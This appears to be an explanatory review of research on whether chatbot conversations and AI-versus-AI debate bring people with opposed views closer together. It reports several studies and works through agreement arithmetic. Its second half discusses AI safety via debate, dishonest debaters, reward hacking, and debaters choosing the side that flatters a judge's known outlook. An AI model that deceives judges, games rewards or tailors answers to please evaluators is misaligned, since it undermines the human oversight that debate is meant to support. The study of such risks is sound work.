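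Sycophancy doesn't easily explain why Hewitt and colleagues' results differ from Conlon and Schwardmann's. Conlon and Schwardmann's suggested opening message told the chatbot which way the user was leaning, whereas Hewitt and colleagues' message did not. Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbot therefore had a clearer cue to flatter users, yet its users converged.

The content of the replies does seem to matter, though. Across Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks, people converged less when a larger share of the chatbot's arguments supported the side they already leaned toward. That share predicted the results better than how flattering the chatbot was.

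Other studies suggest that people need to hear opposing arguments, but that these don't have to come from a human opponent. Walter found no significant difference between the human persuaders and written text. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026) describes an experiment in which a chatbot gave the same opposing arguments in different styles, including reflective questions. On average, people moved 2.5 to 4 percentage points toward the other side. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), people had less trust in a chatbot that opposed them than in the other chatbots, but it changed their opinions more.

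Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, varied which side the user argued. They asked 469 Americans to imagine meeting an outspoken acquaintance, played by a chatbot, at a party. Some participants defended their own view on an issue such as voting by mail while the chatbot argued against it. Others argued against their own view while the chatbot defended it.

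People who defended their own view moved further toward the other side's position than people who played devil's advocate, by 0.20 standard deviations. Their feelings toward people on the two sides of the issue also became more even, by 0.21. Earlier research on classroom debates had suggested that playing devil's advocate would moderate people more.

Another 58 people wrote essays alone. Among people defending their own view, those who faced the chatbot moved 0.43 standard deviations further toward the other side than the essay writers. Among the devil's advocates, the chatbot made no clear difference to opinions. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the devil's advocates were less willing to reconsider because they heard an eloquent chatbot defend what they already believed.

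The essay group was small, and 17% of the devil's advocates failed to argue against the chatbot, which probably weakened the results. The effect on feelings was also gone when participants returned two weeks later, although that session covered a different issue.

A chatbot may be able to moderate people's views without supplying opposing arguments. *Beyond argumentation* reports two experiments with 5,000 participants in which a chatbot asked people to spell out the arguments for their position. People with extreme views became more moderate than people who used AI only to correct their grammar. The conversations suggest that they moderated because they considered other perspectives more, rather than because they argued better. A month later, the effects had partly faded.

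These studies make it more plausible that Hewitt and colleagues' participants failed to converge because the other side's reasons got too little attention in their conversations. Counting the arguments for each side in the transcripts would help test this.

### Warmer feelings, unchanged opinions

Some studies seem to disagree only because they measure different kinds of polarization. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026), 1,983 Democrats and Republicans discussed an issue of their choice with a chatbot. The chatbot posed as a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with the participant.

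Kim and colleagues measured affective polarization as people's warmth toward their own party minus their warmth toward the other party, each on a 100-point scale. They used an agreeing chatbot from the participant's own party as the baseline. An agreeing chatbot from the other party reduced affective polarization by 5.3 points, mainly by making people warmer toward the other party. A disagreeing chatbot from their own party reduced it by 3.1 points, mainly by making them colder toward their own party.

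People's own opinions became neither more nor less extreme. The same experiment would therefore show depolarization if researchers measured feelings, but no change if they measured opinions. Almost all the effects had disappeared a month later. The experiment had no group that skipped the political conversation, so part of the 5.3 points could also come from the baseline chatbot making people more partisan.

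These results are some evidence against the idea that hearing opposing arguments moderates opinions, because the disagreeing chatbots didn't have that effect. But the conversations lasted at most four exchanges, and people may find it easier to dismiss arguments from a chatbot that presents itself as partisan.

Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, found that opinions and hostility moved in opposite directions outside the laboratory. They studied 6.9 million posts and comments on Reddit's largest political forum, comparing the months before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, with the same months a year earlier as a control. They scored each comment's politics by whether its phrases were more common in speeches by Democrats in Congress ("gun violence") or Republicans ("illegal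 immigrants").

After the release, comments by left-leaning users shifted left and comments by right-leaning users shifted right, each by about 0.003 on a scale from −1 to 1. Wang and colleagues calculate that even this small shift would move a typical partisan comment into the most extreme 30% on its side. Comments also became slightly less toxic and hostile.

Wang and colleagues think that people were using ChatGPT to write replies and that it echoed the posts they were answering. Replies that looked AI-written leaned toward the original post's politics. This moderated replies to opponents but reinforced partisanship in replies to allies, and the second effect was stronger. If Wang and colleagues are right, ChatGPT's tendency to agree can either moderate or polarize people, depending on whether they are talking with opponents or allies.

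The evidence that AI caused the change is indirect. The detection software gave the average comment a 29% chance of being written by a human, even though about three-quarters of the months studied came before ChatGPT's release. Wang and colleagues also caution that they measured what people posted, which may differ from what those people believed.

### An experiment that could decide

The conflict between the two large experiments could still come from how they measured spread, the difference between choices and attitudes, the form of the questions, or how much the conversations covered the other side. A single experiment could compare these explanations.

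Researchers could ask people to rate fixed proposals, such as cutting the corporate tax rate to 15%, and to name the rate they would prefer. The same people would also divide $3 between a group campaigning for the cut and one campaigning against it. Before giving their final answers, they would have one of four randomly assigned conversations:

- a chat about travel with a chatbot
- a chat about the policy with an ordinary chatbot
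- a chat about the policy with the same chatbot, instructed to give equally many reasons on each side
- a discussion with a human opponent who has the same list of reasons

The travel group would be the comparison for the other three. Each explanation predicts a different result:

| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Measure of spread | The ordinary chatbot narrows the gap between the initial camps but not the standard deviation |
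| Choices or attitudes | The ordinary chatbot makes people's donations converge, but not their ratings |
| Form of the question | The ordinary chatbot makes preferred tax rates converge, but not support for the fixed cut |
| Too few opposing reasons | The balanced chatbot narrows disagreement about as much as the human opponent does, and the ordinary one does not |
| No human opponent | Only the discussion with a human narrows disagreement |

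More than one explanation could be right. The researchers should also measure warmth toward opponents and repeat all the questions a month later, since several of these effects faded.

They could also vary what users tell the chatbot about themselves. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, show mathematically that varying a user's stated preferences and prior beliefs separately can reveal how much an AI's advice depends on the facts. For example, some users could say they want a tax cut but doubt it would help the economy, while others say they dislike the cut but expect it to help. If the chatbot gave the first group mostly arguments for the cut and the second mostly arguments against it, it would be following what users want rather than what they believe.

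## Whether debate between AI systems brings opposed judges together

AI debate avoids one problem with AI advisors, because people who judge the same debate hear the same arguments for both sides. But it was designed to help train AI models, not to settle human disagreements. AI companies train models partly by having people reward good answers, which stops working when the answers are too complicated for those people to judge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) suggested that two AI systems could argue about the answer while a person decides which one said the most true and useful things. Training would reward each system for winning, so each would have a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

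One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose, in a small version, that one system falsely claims there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six. The judge can't count them all, but can add and can check whether a single number is prime. The other system asks how many of the seven are in each half of the range. If the liar answers four up to 8 and three from 9 to 16, the first figure is true, so the other system challenges the second. After two more splits, the liar has to claim that 15 or 16 is prime, and the judge can see that neither is. A range of a trillion numbers would take about 40 splits.

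Two judges with opposite hunches about the number of primes would come to agree, because both can check whether a number such as 15 is prime. An argument about face masks might instead depend on whether to believe a health agency. Two judges who disagree about that could hear the same debate and still move apart, like the two people who trusted the same source to different degrees.

Irving and colleagues foresaw this problem. A dishonest debater might open with a false claim that the judge already believes, and the honest debater's reply might rely on premises that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't. They also worried about belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether its conclusion seems true, which resembles biased assimilation.

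Such judges could also spoil the training. Suppose 70% of judges believe a myth, and a debate changes the minds of a quarter of those believers. If everyone else keeps their view, the honest debater gets only 47.5% of the votes (30% + 17.5%), so training would tend to reward arguing for the myth.

Debaters can argue about the hidden cause of a disagreement, which gives debate one advantage over a fixed set of studies. Alice and Bob polarized over the chess game because they disagreed about who was playing white. A debater who noticed this could point it out, and the judges could settle the question by asking the players.

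Google DeepMind has since trained models through debate on mathematics problems, with an AI judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that this reduced reward hacking, in which a model learns to get high marks from the judge without solving the problem. But people don't start with strong opinions about the answers to mathematics exercises, so this result doesn't show whether debate brings opposed judges together.

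### Mainstream and skeptical judges on COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) selected judges from 650 Americans based on their views about COVID-19. They chose 34 people with mainstream views and 34 skeptics, who thought the virus was man-made and doubted vaccines and masks. The judges had to say whether claims about COVID-19 were true. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. Experts had already checked the claims against scientific papers.

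In a debate session, two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o argued over three rounds, one for "true" and the other for "false". They cited sources, and the judge could question them. In a consultancy session, a single copy argued for an assigned answer, which was correct in about half the sessions. Judges gave an answer and a confidence rating before and after each session. There were 448 sessions of each kind.

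Debate raised accuracy from 64.2% to 71.1% among mainstream judges and from 62.0% to 69.0% among skeptics. With consultancy, accuracy fell from 63.4% to about 56% among mainstream judges but rose from 59.3% to 64.3% among skeptics. The fall came largely from sessions in which a mainstream judge began with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one. Only 39.5% of those judges kept the right answer, compared with 60.9% of skeptics in the same position.

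Practice and selection could explain some of debate's advantage over consultancy. The judges did the consultancy sessions first, and Rahman and colleagues then picked 51 of the 68 judges for the debates, favoring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The rise in accuracy within the debate sessions is better evidence for debate, although the study had no control group that spent as long thinking about the claims without a debate and then answered again.

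The two groups were also almost equally accurate at the start, so they disagreed less about these claims than their general views would suggest. Someone who trusts masks and someone who thinks they are useless can both accept that cloth masks are worse than surgical ones. The experiment is therefore a fairly weak test of whether debate can bring opponents together.

### From accuracy to agreement

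Two judges who answer the same true-or-false question agree if they are both right or both wrong. If one is right with probability p and the other with probability q, and their mistakes are independent, then

chance of agreement = p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q)

Before the debates, a mainstream judge and a skeptic would agree on about 53% of claims (0.642 × 0.620 + 0.358 × 0.380). Afterwards they would agree on about 58% (0.711 × 0.690 + 0.289 × 0.310). Each group's accuracy rises by about seven points, but their expected agreement rises by only about five. Judges who are right 70% of the time still contradict each other often, and even if both groups reached 90% accuracy, they would agree on only 82% of claims.

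The judges' mistakes probably weren't independent. Suppose each group gets three claims out of ten wrong. If both groups get the same three wrong because those claims are hard, they agree on all ten. If mainstream judges err in favor of official advice and skeptics err against it, each group could get a different three wrong, and they would agree on only four.

The accuracy figures alone are therefore very weak evidence about agreement. They are consistent with any level of agreement from 26% to 98% before the debates and from 40% to 98% afterwards. Agreement could even have fallen while both groups became more accurate.

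Rahman and colleagues report that AI judges reached the same verdict as the human judges about two-thirds of the time after debates, but their main results don't include how often mainstream and skeptical judges agreed with each other. The 448 debate sessions covered at most 121 claims, which means many claims must have had more than one judge, and someone could use the published data to compare their verdicts. That comparison would be imperfect because each judge's questions influenced what the debaters said next, so two judges of the same claim didn't hear quite the same debate.

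Other researchers have measured disagreement directly, but not after debates between AI systems. Hewitt and colleagues tracked the gap between the parties after ordinary conversations with a chatbot, and Zhu and colleagues had people argue with a chatbot themselves.

### Debates about unfamiliar science

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) provide a better test in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, because their two groups started with very different answers. They analyzed answers from 507 people across five versions of the experiment, which covered ten scientific developments, including supersonic aircraft and images of black holes.

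Participants first said whether they thought people had ever built reliable supersonic aircraft. They then chose between two more specific statements, each fitting one of the two beliefs. For instance, one statement was that the United States restricted an existing market by banning supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which is true, and the other was that it funded some research and gave up because such flights weren't viable. Some participants then read a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, each defending one statement, and chose again.

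Among the 92 people who judged the same statements before and after reading a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. About 21% switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and 4% switched from right to wrong. Among the 80 people in the consultancy version, accuracy stayed roughly flat, going from 51.3% to 48.8%, but average confidence rose from 57% to 73%. The debate readers started less accurate, so they had more room to improve.

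The table applies the agreement formula to both studies. The first group has mainstream views on COVID-19 or the correct general belief about the science, and the second group has the opposing view. Each cell gives the figures before and after.

| | First group's accuracy | Second group's accuracy | Expected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 64.2%, 71.1% | 62.0%, 69.0% | 53%, 58% |
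| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 63.4%, 56.0% | 59.3%, 64.3% | 52%, 52% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 61.7%, 70.2% | 20.0%, 44.4% | 43%, 48% |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 60.4%, 58.3% | 37.5%, 34.4% | 47%, 47% |

Expected agreement rises by about five points after debate in both studies and doesn't change after consultancy. But two people with opposite beliefs about the science would still disagree slightly more often than not after reading a debate.

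For the science questions, disagreement can also be measured more simply, as the gap in accuracy between the two groups. The true statement always fits the correct general belief, so each group's accuracy is also the share of its members who took that side. The gap fell from about 42 points to 26 after debate, but stayed at 23 or 24 in the consultancy version. In debate, both groups moved toward the truth, which is parallel updating, and the gap narrowed because the mistaken group moved further.

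This is the most direct evidence in either study that AI debate can bring opposed people closer together. But each group had fewer than 50 people, and neither group's improvement was statistically significant on its own. Carro and colleagues also chose unfamiliar topics because they expected people's beliefs about them to be weak.

Debaters may also win people over without better arguments. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that how a debater presents its case can shift human verdicts in its favor, whether or not it is right.

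Another 89 people read a debate about one statement and then answered a question about a related one. For example, they might read about the American ban and then say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Their accuracy was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% on the new question. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit carried over, because people questioned on the same statement they had read about scored a similar 57.6%. But 58.4% was not significantly better than guessing, and the margin of error on the comparison runs from 15 points worse to 13 points better. Someone who concedes one point about American policy may still doubt that supersonic aircraft exist, and will bring that doubt to the next argument.

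### AI systems as judges

Human judges are slow and expensive, so AI companies would like AI systems to judge debates too. Carro and colleagues found mixed results. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% after reading the debates, but Google's much smaller Gemma 3 fell from 72% to 48%.

They also instructed AI judges to hold either the correct or the mistaken general belief. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, the debate raised the accuracy of judges with the correct belief from 91.2% to 97.1% and lowered the accuracy of judges with the mistaken belief from 10.9% to 3.9%. So the debate produced belief polarization. By the formula above, expected agreement between the two kinds of judge fell from 18% to 7%.

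This is limited evidence about people, because some of the judges may just have been playing their parts well. The judges were instructed to answer authentically from their assigned point of view, but to change it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. Other models behaved differently. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro held the mistaken belief, for instance, its accuracy rose from 4% to 20%. Rahman and colleagues also gave AI judges the views and backgrounds of their human participants, and those judges reached 78.5% accuracy after debate, compared with 70.1% for the humans.

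Debate may help some judges more than others partly because they respond differently to objections. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), replacing consultancy with debate cut errors by 7.4 percentage points with one set of Qwen models but by only 1.2 points with OpenAI's gpt-oss. The Qwen judge sometimes checked the disputed point in response to an objection. The gpt-oss judge mostly treated the objection as one more opinion to defer to, and 92% of its verdicts stayed the same.

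### Juries of judges

Irving and colleagues suggested that a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges might be better than one judge's verdict. If each of three judges is right with probability p, independently of the others, the majority is right with probability

3p² − 2p³

If each judge has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 65% of the time, but if each has a 40% chance, the majority is right only about 35% of the time. A majority vote is therefore more accurate than a single judge only when each judge is right more than half the time. A jury can help after a debate that has raised the judges' accuracy above 50%, but it won't correct a mistake that most of them share.

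After the experiment, Carro and colleagues grouped people who had read debates on the same subject into 72 three-person juries, though the jurors never met. Majority verdicts were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. The researchers also weighted each vote by the juror's confidence, so one juror who was 90% confident would outvote two who were 40% confident. This raised the figures to 45.8% and 65.3%.

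The verdict still depended heavily on who was on the jury. With weighted votes, juries in which most members had the correct general belief went from being right 72% of the time to 86%, while those in which most had the mistaken belief went from 19% to 44%. Voting also gives the group a single answer without bringing its members closer together, so a juror who loses a two-to-one vote may be as sure as before.

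Letting people talk to each other after the debate made little difference. In one version of the experiment, 127 people discussed the question in small groups for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, and only about one in ten changed their answer.

AI judges changed their answers more readily when they discussed a debate, and often in the wrong direction. In panels made up entirely of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority were about three times as likely to switch as those in the majority. Correct minorities gave way more often than mistaken ones:

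| Share of minority judges who switched | Correct minority | Mistaken minority |
|---|---|---|
| Three judges, same model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven judges, same model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges, mixed models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges, mixed models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

Mixing models reversed the pattern, but the effect was statistically clear only with seven judges. Carro and colleagues also gave the judges in the mixed panels different personal backgrounds, so the variety of models may not fully explain the reversal.

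Requiring three-judge panels of the same model to reach a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. The panels reached agreement partly by persuading correct judges to change their answers.

Another weakness of AI juries is that similar models make similar mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026) tested juries made up of small language models and found that the best jury of three was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge. If r is the correlation between the judges' errors, the variance of the average error of K judges is a single judge's variance multiplied by

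(1 + (K − 1)r) / K

With three judges, this fraction is one-third if their errors are uncorrelated and two-thirds if the correlation is 0.5. If the judges always make the same errors, the fraction is 1 and the extra judges add nothing.

### Questions without a known answer

Both human experiments measured accuracy, so they used questions with known answers. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that this limits what they can study, since the subjects on which people have the strongest beliefs often have no agreed answer. Two people could read a debate about lowering the voting age, accept the same facts about how 16-year-olds vote, and still disagree about whether to let them.

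Irving and colleagues had a similar doubt. In an informal game, two people who could see a photograph argued about whether it showed a cat or a dog, and the judge could see only a single pixel. The honest player usually won. The researchers thought a reader could accept this result and still doubt that debate would work for complex moral questions, where the judge's first reaction might be wrong and hard to shift.

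Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested debate on 145 moral dilemmas and other contested questions, though with an AI judge. They told the debaters that the judge had a particular outlook, such as support for vigilante justice, and let them choose a side. The debaters tended to choose the side that matched the judge's outlook, even though it conflicted with the view they had stated earlier.

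In the original debate proposal, the debaters can choose what to argue for, and can even choose the same answer. This would be a serious problem for bringing opposed people together if the debaters knew the judges' politics. A liberal and a conservative could each watch two AI systems agree with them, which would be no better than consulting a flattering AI advisor.

Assigning the sides in advance prevents this, but one system may then have to argue against the answer it would otherwise give. The debaters in the 2025 experiment were more persuasive when they defended the answer they had given before the debate. If human judges respond the same way, a debate about the voting age could bring a liberal and a conservative closer together by moving both toward whatever answer the AI systems had already given.

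Researchers could test whether debate between AI systems brings opposed judges together even if they don't know the right answer. They would need to show the same debate to judges on both sides, count how often the two sides' verdicts match before and after, and check whether the verdicts move toward the models' own opinion.
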